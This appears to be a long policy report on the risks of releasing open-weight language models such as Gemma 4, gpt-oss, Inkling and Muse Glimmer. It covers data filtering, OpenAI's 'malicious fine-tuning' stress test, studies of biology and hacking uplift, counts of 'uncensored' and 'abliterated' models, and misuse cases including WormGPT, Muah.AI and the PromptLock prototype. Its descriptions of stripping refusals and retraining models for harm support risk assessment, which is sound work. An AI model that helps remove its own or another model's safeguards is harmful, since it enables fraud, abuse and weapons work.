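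- Training methods. Nobody has a way of removing knowledge that reliably survives fine-tuning, of planting false beliefs without side effects, or of stopping an altered model from using hazardous information in its prompt.
- Tests. There is no standard set of attacks, and trying every combination would cost too much. Hosting sites also have thousands of altered models to check.
- Partial release. A developer could keep some of a model's layers on its own server, but attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden parts. Encrypted models are practical only up to tens of millions of parameters, and Gemma's smallest has five billion.
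- Tracing. Researchers want to identify a model's origin from its weights or behaviour, for example with a hidden watermark that survives modification.

The first two groups matter most for an irreversible release. With better tests, a developer would know when not to publish, and tracing would help people study the damage afterwards, but neither would make a published model safer. The reviewers say it isn't clear that developers can build in enough resistance to be a meaningful barrier.

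O'Brien and colleagues are more hopeful about filtering out entire scientific fields. Narrow scientific topics have been harder to remove, and so have general tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. Their explanation is that precise facts come from a small share of the documents, whereas a model can pick up rudeness or obedience almost anywhere. If they are right, a developer could use filtering to keep details of dangerous viruses out of Gemma, but not to stop it from writing a scam email.

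### What Google discloses about Gemma 4

The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* briefly describes how Google filtered the pre-training data. Google removed certain personal and other sensitive data, as well as benchmark questions, which the model could otherwise have answered from memory. It also tried to reduce "unwanted or unsafe utterances" and word-for-word repetition of the training text. Google filtered the fine-tuning examples to remove unsafe or toxic replies, duplicates and cases in which a model misidentified itself.

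The report mentions no filter for knowledge of biological weapons, chemical weapons or hacking, and gives no amounts for the filters it does mention. Google may have used such a filter without describing it. But filtering against unsafe utterances mainly targets behaviour, where the evidence for filtering is weakest, so the report is not enough reason to assume that Gemma 4 has the kind of protection that O'Brien and colleagues tested.

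Other developers do the same. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful data, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how well the filtering worked. Developers have some reason to withhold details, because a full list of removed documents would show attackers what to read. O'Brien and colleagues dealt with this by publishing their code and models but withholding the documents they had filtered out. Google could do something similar, or at least publish the share of text removed and the change in test scores.

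Google publishes the pre-trained version of Gemma 4, which has had no refusal training, so outside researchers can test it for hazardous knowledge. But they cannot tell from a low score whether Google filtered hazardous material out of the training data or the model was too small to retain it.

Hazardous knowledge can also enter Gemma through text written by Gemini 3, which formed part of its training data. Google would have to filter that text as carefully as web pages. Filtering can still work when a model is distilled. O'Brien and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers distilled small models, with up to 500 million parameters, on filtered text and robustly suppressed the unwanted knowledge. A student model has little chance to learn a subject from its teacher if the text used for distillation doesn't cover it.

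### The cost to biologists and security teams

Filtering could still make a model less useful to biologists, even though *Deep Ignorance* found no general loss. The team used high-school and college questions to check whether the models kept useful biology, but left out virology and medical genetics because they overlapped too much with the hazardous questions. Legitimate users would be most likely to notice a loss in those two fields, and a word search for terms like "pathogen" could easily catch ordinary papers on infectious disease.

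Fine-tuning may not repair the damage, either. If a filtered model withstands an attacker's fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biology, it will probably also withstand a vaccine laboratory's attempt to teach it the same subject. The laboratory can instead put the relevant papers in the prompt, which makes filtering less of a hindrance to honest scientists, but an attacker can do the same.

Dangerous hacking knowledge is harder to remove without losing useful abilities, because someone who repairs a flaw has to understand how an attacker would use it, and attackers and defenders both need a model that reads code well. Casper and colleagues list this overlap between attack and defence as an open question for filtering. A laboratory could still leave out specialised training, such as the cybersecurity practice tasks that Z.ai gave GLM-5.3, but a model that was good at programming would keep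 much of the underlying skill. Security teams would also lose some of the help that Hugging Face sought from open models in July.

A laboratory with both closed and open models can limit these losses better than one with only open models. Google trained Gemma 4 from scratch, so it could leave dangerous virology out of the next Gemma while keeping it in Gemini, where it can check who users are and log their requests. Virologists at established institutions could still use Gemini. Users who depend on a free download, such as rural clinics, would lose the most, though few such clinics need to know how a virus becomes more transmissible.

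## What worst-case tests show about help with biological weapons and hacking

Neither data filtering nor tamper-resistant training is reliable enough yet for a developer to depend on when a release cannot be undone. Before publishing weights, a developer therefore needs to know how much help the model could give after someone removes its refusals and trains it further. OpenAI tried to measure this by attacking its own model, gpt-oss, and published the results when it released the model in August 2025.

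### Why tests of the released model understate the danger

In one of OpenAI's tests, a model writes long answers to questions about making biological weapons, and a grading program compares them with detailed marking notes. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, so its score didn't measure how much biology it knew. After OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to comply and to do better at biology, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20 per cent.

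Wallace and colleagues, who ran the study, call this method malicious fine-tuning. The developer trains a copy of its own model to be as dangerous as possible, tests the copy and never publishes it. The training removes the model's refusals, which gives access to what it already knows, and tries to add ability in the dangerous field. Attackers could do both. Others might add dangerous ability by accident, because training a model for ordinary science or security work can improve the same skills.

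Developers of earlier open models had mostly estimated harm by counting how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues cite the first Gemma report and Meta's Llama 3 report as examples, and object that such counts apply only to the released version.

Malicious fine-tuning gives an estimate of the harm a model could enable, but it doesn't establish an upper limit. The developer learns what its own staff could get out of the model with the data, tools and time they had. An attacker a year later may have better data and tools, or more time.

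### The attacker OpenAI assumed

Wallace and colleagues imagined a technically skilled attacker who had good training software and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, and who could collect specialist data but could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. They simulated this attacker using OpenAI's best training methods.

At roughly $3 an hour for an H100 chip, the 2.1 million chip-hours that OpenAI spent on training the larger gpt-oss would cost about $6 million. An attacker with a budget near the top of the assumed range could pay for the whole original training run, and would mainly lack the expertise, the data and the money for repeated failed attempts. Few extremists or criminals have such resources, so the results probably overstate what most of them could do with gpt-oss, though a government might do better.

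OpenAI assesses dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks. In biology, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices enough additional help to create known biological threats. OpenAI had placed its closed model o3 below that level, which made o3 a useful baseline. For the biology tests, OpenAI used a version of o3 trained not to refuse, to represent what an attacker might get by tricking the closed model. The open-weight models used for comparison were DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, all of them Chinese.

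A model weaker than o3 could still be close to the danger level. In July 2025, a month before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology.

Retraining brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero, and the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA. Because this attacker could remove the refusals with little loss, the remaining question was how much knowledge the model contained.

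### Biology results

OpenAI used four tests of its own. The table compares the retrained gpt-oss with human experts, o3 and the open rivals. The expert scores come from OpenAI's model card, except the 20 per cent figure, which comes from Wallace and colleagues.

| Test | Expert score | Against experts | Against o3 | Against open rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
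| Finding mistakes in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert | Lower | Lower | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | About 20% | Higher | Lower | No clear difference |
| Finding mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% for a strong expert | Lower | Lower | Clearly better |

The one-point lead over o3 is too small to matter. In the model card, which covers the final version of gpt-oss rather than a slightly earlier one, o3 scores highest on that test too.

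The model was much better at answering questions than at working out why an experiment had failed. OpenAI gave it extra training in this kind of troubleshooting, but it still did worse than the experts. Someone working alone in a laboratory badly needs to be able to troubleshoot, because biological procedures often fail for reasons that aren't in the written instructions.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies the risks of biotechnology, ran four more sets of questions. On average, the retrained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access. SecureBio also tested the model by hand and on longer tasks, and found it less reliable and less thorough than o3. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio to include, so OpenAI did those comparisons itself.

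OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the retrained model did not reach the High level in biology, chemistry or hacking. Wallace and colleagues add that gpt-oss may add slightly to the biological ability that open models already offered. The best evidence for this is in the last row of the table, which shows a test OpenAI built from procedures that scientists had used but that nobody could find online. Even before retraining, gpt-oss scored higher on this test than competing open models.

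OpenAI also counted gpt-oss's text-only input as a limitation, since a lot of laboratory work depends on what a sample looks like. Gemma 4 accepts images, so Google can't point to the same limitation.

### Hacking results

For hacking, OpenAI used capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text. It trained gpt-oss on 264 of the easier exercises and kept the professional ones for the final test. It also used five simulated computer networks, each requiring a complete attack of several steps. OpenAI graded four of the five as easy.

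Retraining raised the score on the professional exercises by less than the margin of error and left it three points below o3's. On the simulated networks, every model, including o3, scored zero without help. Wallace and colleagues report some success when the models received hints, but OpenAI writes in the model card that no model solved any network even with hints. The two documents cover slightly different versions of gpt-oss, which may explain the disagreement.

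Malicious fine-tuning achieved much less in hacking than in biology, partly because the original model never refused the hacking exercises, so there were no refusals to remove. Web access also helped less. It was a great help with biology but produced useful information in only 4 per cent of the hacking attempts. For this model at least, testing the released version came close to showing the worst case in hacking but badly understated it in biology.

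Most of the failures came from weaknesses in carrying out any long computer task and had little to do with security. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on such tasks, but the model still wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, ignored hints and abandoned promising approaches too early. The test results will therefore become less reassuring as small models get better at ordinary computer work, whether or not anyone trains them to hack.

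An attacker can also keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional exercise to solve three-quarters of them. Someone searching published source code for flaws on a private machine could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system probably couldn't, because hundreds of failures would attract attention.

### The missing test of the rival models

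OpenAI retrained gpt-oss but not DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 Thinking, and it gave those three models no web access in its own biology tests. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore underestimated what an attacker could do with them.

This flaw makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was. With the same training, the rivals would probably have scored higher, and gpt-oss would have added even less to the existing danger. The fairest comparison in the study is between the original models without web access, and there another open model scored about as well as gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. OpenAI's conclusion about marginal risk is therefore fairly secure. But the flaw also means that the worst case for the existing models, and so the total danger, was higher than the published scores suggest.

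gpt-oss may also gain more from hostile training than the other models do. Wallace and colleagues mention that some models may be easier to fine-tune and run than others, but they did not measure this. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 are several times larger than gpt-oss, so an attacker would need more equipment to retrain them. Two models with equal scores can therefore differ a lot in how many people could use them to cause harm.

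Other shortcuts probably made the estimate too low. The training sets were small and contained no examples of newly discovered flaws in real software. The team gave the model fairly simple tools and did not try to restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. It also tested only the larger gpt-oss model. That model's score should be an upper limit for the 20-billion-parameter version, the one that fits on an ordinary computer, but nobody measured how much lower the smaller model would score.

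OpenAI let outside reviewers check the method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. It declined, for example, to use better supporting software in every test because it expected little gain.

Wallace and colleagues warn that if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open models may reach High, so they do not treat the result as grounds for later releases. They recommend assessing absolute as well as marginal risk so that small increases in risk don't add up to a dangerous level.

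### What Google discloses about Gemma 4

Google describes its safety tests in a few paragraphs of the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*. It tested Gemma 4 without filters and says the model undergoes the same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini. The report gives no scores for biological, chemical or hacking ability and describes no test of a version retrained for harm.

Google's report on Gemma 3 was slightly more specific. Google tested the models with multiple-choice questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards and judged their knowledge to be low, again without publishing the scores. That judgement doesn't apply to Gemma 4, whose largest model correctly answers twice as many of the hard science questions in GPQA Diamond as Gemma 3 did.

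OpenAI's results for gpt-oss can't substitute for the missing test either, because the largest Gemma 4 model is more capable than gpt-oss by several general measures, despite having about a quarter as many parameters.

| | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 80.1 | 84.3 |
| Very hard academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 14.9 | 19.5 |
| Academic questions in many languages (MMMLU) | 81.3 | 88.4 |
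| Competitive programming rating (Codeforces) | 2463 | 2150 |

Each company tested its own model, so small differences mean little. But these figures give no reason to think that a maliciously trained Gemma 4 would be weaker at biology than the maliciously trained gpt-oss.

Google may well have better evidence than it has published, including the results of tests on Gemini 3 itself. But readers of the technical report cannot check this, and developers have less reason to test a closed model for the dangers of hostile fine-tuning.

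### Inkling and Muse Glimmer

Thinking Machines Lab used three kinds of evidence before releasing Inkling and Inkling-Small. Its own staff tested what the models knew about weapons and hacking and whether they could use that knowledge in realistic settings. Four outside organisations had early access, and one, FAR.AI, concentrated on weapons and hacking. The company also ran a fine-tuning study to draw out the models' worst-case abilities. NVIDIA's *thinkingmachines inkling*, a documentation page for developers, adds that the tests included versions of the models with suppressed refusals.

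In the company's internal tests, both models performed in line with other open-weight models. This supports the company's conclusion that the release would probably add no material risk, but how dangerous the two models are depends on how dangerous the others were. Judging whether Inkling could help someone make a weapon requires a comparison with human experts or unaided novices, like the one OpenAI gave.

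Inkling is also much larger than Gemma. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* lists about a trillion parameters for Inkling and 276 billion for Inkling-Small, so even the smaller model has about nine times as many as the largest Gemma. Still, Inkling shows that a company much smaller than Google can organise outside tests and a hostile fine-tuning study before a release.

Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters, is much closer to Gemma in size. The model card that Unsloth reproduces with its copy of the weights covers chemical and biological risks, hacking, and loss of control, and it rates the chemical and biological risk as moderate at most. Google gives no such rating in the Gemma 4 report. However, the Muse Glimmer card leaves out the scores behind its rating, so an outsider can't tell how close the model came to the next level.

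Meta wrote much more about the risks of the closed model from which it distilled Muse Glimmer than about those of Muse Glimmer itself, even though the closed model is the one it could still correct after launch. The *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* covers the same three kinds of risk, the company's risk thresholds and the decision to launch. Meta could use the report's results as a rough upper limit for the smaller model.

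Muse Glimmer's modest ability reduces the risk of releasing it. In *Muse Glimmer*, the testing company Artificial Analysis gives the model 6 points on an index of general capability, compared with a median of 12 for open models of similar size. Other open models that run on the same hardware would probably serve an attacker better.

### What happened when novices used AI in a laboratory

All these tests measure what a model can write, but to make a weapon, a person also has to carry out the work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied that step in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety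 filters switched off.

For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They made a harmless virus that researchers use in gene therapy. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks.

Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher rate. The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

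Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 19 per cent of participants would finish without AI and 40 per cent with it, and a separate panel of experts and forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 per cent. Far fewer succeeded, so the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The partial results lean towards a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people with AI than without it reached the step. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than a test planned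 in advance.

People with AI were also more likely to start the tasks. If that holds outside the trial, models could increase the number of attempts as well as each attempt's chance of success.

The models helped least where the work required precise technical choices. In a DNA assembly task, they often named the wrong sequences and materials, and novices could not tell. People who used the models more did no better than people who used them less. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone.

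### Why a second study found a large effect

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison.

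The comparison with experts makes the novices look better than it should, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. The samples were also small, with 10 people from outside the sciences and 47 with scientific or technical backgrounds. But the interval begins at 2.63, which leaves little doubt that AI helped. The models often did better alone than when a novice was using them.

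Both teams used models from about the same period, so the kind of task probably explains most of the difference in their results. AI made novices much better at answering questions about biology but, at most, moderately better at practical work. OpenAI's multiple-choice results therefore deserve less weight than its troubleshooting results, in which gpt-oss did worse than the experts. It also means a developer can't use a high score on written questions to estimate how many people could make a weapon.

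Hong and colleagues warn against using their trial to estimate the worst case, since models have improved and future users may have better tools. But the trial's age makes it more relevant to Gemma in one respect. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that home computers could run models about as good as frontier models from six to twelve months earlier. If so, the leading models of mid-2025 are a reasonable stand-in for what a person could run at home by mid-2026.

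The trial is an imperfect guide to small open-weight models, which have less factual knowledge than the closed models it tested and would presumably give a novice wrong answers more often. An attacker could also retrain a small model to help with an attack, which nobody in the trial did. No published trial has tested novices with an open-weight model deliberately made more dangerous, and such a trial would be hard to run safely.

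The trial also left out steps that would stop many real attackers. The researchers supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project.

### Hacking ability of the largest open models

Hacking is easier to study than biology because a simulated network can closely resemble a real one. It is also the field where open models have advanced most visibly. In July 2026, the British institute AISI published tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two much larger Chinese models that are the baseline for judging any small release.

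On 70 short tasks ranging from beginner to expert difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed Anthropic model released four months earlier. AISI then gave it a simulated company network of about 20 computers, where a complete 32-step attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. These two comparisons put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the closed models. For open models released in the first nine months of 2025, AISI had found a gap of six to ten months.

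AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have underestimated them slightly. On the other hand, its simulated networks had no staff or software to stop the attack.

*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the American government testers at CAISI, uses a different method but also places the model's hacking ability near that of Opus 4.6. CAISI and AISI agree on short tasks, while the seven-month figure comes from AISI's longer attack. CAISI puts more emphasis on how far GLM-5.2 still trailed the best closed models of the time. These are CAISI's scores, in per cent.

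| | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning known browser flaws into working attacks (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Difficult capture-the-flag exercises (CTF-Archive) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |

Although the lag was only four months, Mythos Preview scored more than two and a half times as high as GLM-5.2 on the browser test, because frontier models had improved unusually fast in the spring of 2026. AISI cautions that its figures do not predict whether open models will make the same jump. GLM-5.3 appeared to make most of that jump in August, when it scored 54.4 on ExploitBench.

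CAISI did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with its safeguards removed. The assessment still gives a baseline for hacking, where removing them would probably have made little difference because the model never refused to develop an attack when the request had no openly malicious wording. It gives almost no baseline for biological weapons, because CAISI did not check whether the model's answers to sensitive biological questions were correct. CAISI measured only how often the model answered and in how much detail, and found that it answered more of these questions than American models did.

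### Where a 30-billion-parameter model stands

Neither AISI's July results nor CAISI's table of scores includes a model of Gemma's size. The nearest direct evidence is OpenAI's test of gpt-oss-120b, in which the model could not complete even an easy simulated attack without help. Less than a year later, GLM-5.2 completed about a third of a much longer one.

Indirect evidence suggests that Gemma 4 31B is closer to the large models in knowledge than in sustained work. It scores 84.3 on GPQA Diamond, compared with the 91.4 that CAISI measured for GLM-5.2. It succeeds only 36 per cent of the time on the command-line tasks in Terminal Bench Hard, and the other Gemma 4 models succeed 18 per cent of the time or less. A model that fails most single tasks of this kind is unlikely to complete a long cyberattack unaided.

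Gemma 3 27B, however, scored only 4 per cent on the same test. On a simulated customer-service job that requires using software tools, the score rose from 3 per cent with Gemma 3 to 69 per cent with Gemma 4. Small models are therefore improving quickly at the general computer work that limited gpt-oss.

If Epoch AI's lag of six to twelve months applied to hacking, a model running on a home computer would match Opus 4.6, and with it GLM-5.2, between August 2026 and February 2027. The true date is probably later, because Epoch AI based its estimate on general benchmarks, and small models seem to do worst on the long tasks that matter most in an attack.

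Most attackers have little reason to settle for a small model. AISI estimates that one full attempt at the 32-step attack costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 at Z.ai's advertised prices, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Those prices weaken the argument that Gemma puts hacking within reach of people who can't afford a data centre. Gemma's remaining attraction for attackers is privacy, since renting a large model may leave records with the company that hosts it.

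At such low prices, AISI could also afford to replace these guesses with measurements. Ten attempts by GLM-5.2 would cost about $460, and a 30-billion-parameter model should cost less to run. AISI already has the simulated network, and Google publishes Gemma's weights.

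## What people have done with released models

Tests on a simulated network can measure how much a small model could help an attacker, but they can't show whether any attacker has used one. People have been able to misuse Gemma since February 2024. The evidence of what they have done with it and similar models falls into four grades.

1. Existence. Someone has published a version of a model with its refusals removed.
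2. Download. Other people have copied that version.
3. Harmful use. Someone has used it to commit a crime or hurt people.
4. Necessity. The harm would not have happened, or would have been smaller, if the developer had kept the weights private.

The existence of thousands of modified models doesn't prove that anyone has been harmed, but people may have been harmed even though few cases have been proven.

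### How many modified models exist

In his late 2025 talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Stephen Casper, who researches AI safeguards at MIT, put the number of uncensored models on Hugging Face at some 7,000. To support the figure, he tells the audience to search the site for "uncensored" or "abliterated" and look at the results, rather than citing a study. A similar check in Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) found more than 6,000 models labelled "abliterated", up from about 600 in 2024.

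Researchers have counted uncensored models more carefully. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for a longer list of words and found 8,608 repositories, the pages that hold a model's files. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, started with 1,218 models known to be uncensored and looked for related ones, for instance those linked by shared training data. For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the security company 10a Labs searched in English, Chinese and Japanese and used GPT-5 to sort the results.

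| Source | Date | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casper | Late 2025 | Search results for two words | About 7,000 |
| Michigan Public | May 2026 | Models labelled "abliterated" | Over 6,000 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories matching a list of words | 8,608 |
| Lin and colleagues | Published August 2025 | Models without effective safeguards, including some that never had any | 11,598 |
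| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Modified models, copies, mixtures and harmful training data | 12,360 |

The larger totals call for the most caution. Only 3,471 of the repositories that 10a Labs found were original modified models. Another 8,164 were compressed copies of such models, and the rest were mixtures of several models or sets of training data. A figure near 3,500 is therefore a better estimate than one near 12,000 of how often people have removed a model's safeguards and published the result. Even that is approximate, because nobody checked GPT-5's sorting of the repositories by hand. Lin and colleagues' total includes Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary pre-trained model that never had safeguards to remove. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", which also describes harmless fiction.

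All these counts miss versions that people don't publish, and they go out of date quickly. Until November 2025, people published about 89 original modified models a month, according to 10a Labs. Then a free program let people modify a model with a single command, and the rate rose to about 338 a month.

Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are the models people modify most often. 10a Labs traced 57 per cent of the modified models to Western developers and 38 per cent to Chinese ones. Llama accounts for 52 per cent of the Western group and Gemma for 17 per cent, while Qwen makes up 80 per cent of the Chinese group. Llama and Qwen therefore each have about 30 per cent of the total, and Gemma has about 10 per cent.

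That would be about 1,200 Gemma repositories, or about 1 per cent of the 100,000 variants that Google reports. Most people who publish a Gemma variant evidently have another purpose or don't advertise this one. But Sokhansanj found that Gemma's share of modified models rose from 4.2 per cent before March 2025 to 11.9 per cent afterwards, possibly because Google offers Gemma in several sizes to suit different computers.

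Small models make up a large part of the supply of these versions, however people use them. In 10a Labs' data, 41 per cent of the entries have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that suits a laptop or a gaming graphics card.

### How many downloads they have

The modified models in Sokhansanj's study had 43.1 million downloads by September 2025. One ordinary Qwen model with 7 billion parameters had 38.4 million. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of Hugging Face's download history, counts 2.2 billion downloads of all models between June 2020 and August 2025. If the two studies counted downloads the same way, modified models made up about 2 per cent of the total.

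Nobody can convert these download figures into a number of users, just as nobody can for Gemma's billion downloads. The count also leaves out 837 repositories with no download figures and everything that people copied from other sites. Lin and colleagues found a third of the uncensored models they studied on at least one of five other platforms.

A few accounts distribute most of the modified models. Five served 60.6 per cent of the downloads in Sokhansanj's data, and three produced 52 per cent of the compressed copies that 10a Labs found. Hugging Face could therefore make modified models much less convenient to find by acting against a handful of accounts. One of the three accounts in the 10a Labs data, which had published 936 copies, has since disappeared from the site. 10a Labs writes that copies of that account's models survive elsewhere, but doesn't count them.

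According to Michigan Public, models modified to remove refusals can help with security research, and police may use them to simulate terrorist attacks. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a free program for removing refusals, objects to a few companies deciding what everyone else may ask. He argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. Download counts don't show how many people want modified models for these reasons and how many want them for fraud.

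### Services that run on modified models

Applications are a better clue to people's purposes. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, 10a Labs found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. It classed 25 per cent as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. Lin and colleagues had two security professionals review an earlier set of 229 such applications. The reviewers judged only 14 (6 per cent) malicious, all of them for sexual role-play or storytelling, and most of the others benign.

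The two teams used different criteria for what to count and looked at different periods, so both figures may be reasonable. Lin and colleagues' figure is better supported because people checked it. Neither figure is a count of crimes, since someone can publish a hacking program that nobody uses. The applications in 10a Labs' list average seven "stars", GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark.

Websites with paying customers are stronger evidence. Lin and colleagues identified 52 that ran at least partly on uncensored open models. Thirty-seven offered sexual role-play, and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. The model the sites used most often has 13 billion parameters. Twenty-five of the 52 used a model whose licence forbids commercial use, so licence terms had not deterred them even though they operated publicly.

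One of the sites, Muah.AI, had more than 14,000 active users. Lin and colleagues worked out that two of its models were renamed, modified versions of a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. They cite reports that the site offered role-play prompts associated with child sexual abuse. They add that the site has rules against such prompts and has begun to remove them, but that some users have tried to get around the rules.

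Among the cases with a named model, this is the clearest link between small language models and serious harm. It is less clear whether the site needed small models. Its more expensive memberships also included closed models such as GPT-4, so it could buy at least some of its service from a company like OpenAI. But OpenAI can close a customer's account, whereas Meta and Mistral could not stop the site from using model files it already had.

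Sellers on criminal forums also advertise services built on open models. Lin and colleagues found 32 relevant listings on three forums, including some for WormGPT, which its sellers say runs on an open model with 6 billion parameters. The listings show only that these services were offered, and the sellers have reasons to exaggerate. Small open models were a poor choice for this work in 2024. *Malla* (2024), an earlier study of criminal AI services, found that two of OpenAI's older closed models wrote better malicious code and fraudulent emails than two uncensored open ones. Small models have improved greatly since then, so the comparison may no longer hold.

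### Sexual images of children

The strongest evidence that criminals prefer downloadable weights concerns image generators. Casper cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove sexual images of children from the internet. The charity has observed that open models remain offenders' "tool of choice" for making such images because the models can run offline on offenders' own devices, with little chance of moderation or detection.

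This case comes closer than any other to showing that offenders needed an open model, because a closed model can't offer what they want. But it still shows only that they preferred one. Michigan Public reports that people have also used popular closed chatbots to make such material despite their safeguards, so some offenders would presumably have found another way.

Open image models also cause harm when people use them on a website. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* examines tools on Hugging Face that let visitors edit pictures without downloading anything, and finds almost no safeguards against sexual images of real people made without their consent. The group also put up decoy tools that produced no images, and recorded more than 1,000 prompts and pictures in a week. It could record them because it controlled the server the tools ran on, so a similar test isn't possible for models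 that people run on their own laptops.

Gemma and gpt-oss produce text, so none of these images came from them. The offenders' reason for choosing open models would also apply to text, and an altered Gemma 3 wrote abuse stories when the Financial Times tested it. But unlike a language model, an image generator can produce a realistic picture of a particular child, and the amount of harm from image models doesn't show how much harm comes from Gemma.

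### Fraud, malware and terrorism

Reports of AI-assisted crime that name the model often name a closed one. Infosecurity Magazine describes cases from an Anthropic report in which criminals used Claude to plan extortion and to develop and distribute ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. North Koreans used Claude to get remote jobs at technology companies under false identities. Keeping Claude's weights private did not prevent these well-documented harmful uses.

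The evidence about modified open models is mostly anecdotal. Michigan Public reports that a member of a chat room for Islamic State supporters claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI. Someone on a criminal forum recommended Weidmann's program to a person who wanted to make scam calls. Neither story identifies a model or a victim, so they are evidence of interest and perhaps use, but not of harm.

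Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 terrorist plots or attacks in which someone used AI as an operational assistant, according to CTC Sentinel (2026). The cases involve at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. The published figures don't separate open models from closed ones or show how many of the deaths would have happened without AI.

Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism and wrote the article, points out that arrests and prosecutions reflect what people did months or years earlier. Modified models became much easier to make only in late 2025, so any effect on terrorism would hardly have reached the courts by mid-2026. Hadley expects terrorists to adopt modified models because they are cheap, simple to use and hard to detect, but his incident records can't yet confirm that forecast.

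### PromptLock

In August 2025, the month OpenAI released gpt-oss, the Slovak security company ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. According to iTnews' *ESET spots "PromptLock" AI-powered ransomware*, the program used gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open models, to write malicious code on the infected machine. The case appeared to give opponents of release an ideal example of a criminal using a frontier laboratory's small model in ransomware within weeks of its release.

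Md Raz, a doctoral student at New York University, and his colleagues built PromptLock to demonstrate what language models could do in a ransomware attack. ESET learned this two days after its announcement, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. The prototype was mistaken for criminal malware because the team had tested it on VirusTotal, a public site that checks files for malware, without clearly marking it as research. It didn't work outside the laboratory, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*.

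Despite its headline claim, ESET said at the outset that the program, PromptLock, looked like a proof of concept or unfinished work. The Hacker News (2025) reports that ESET later posted a correction, but the original story had already spread. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents and hazards has an entry, *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), which correctly describes a prototype that caused no harm. But anyone who counted the monitor's entries without reading them would count PromptLock as an attack.

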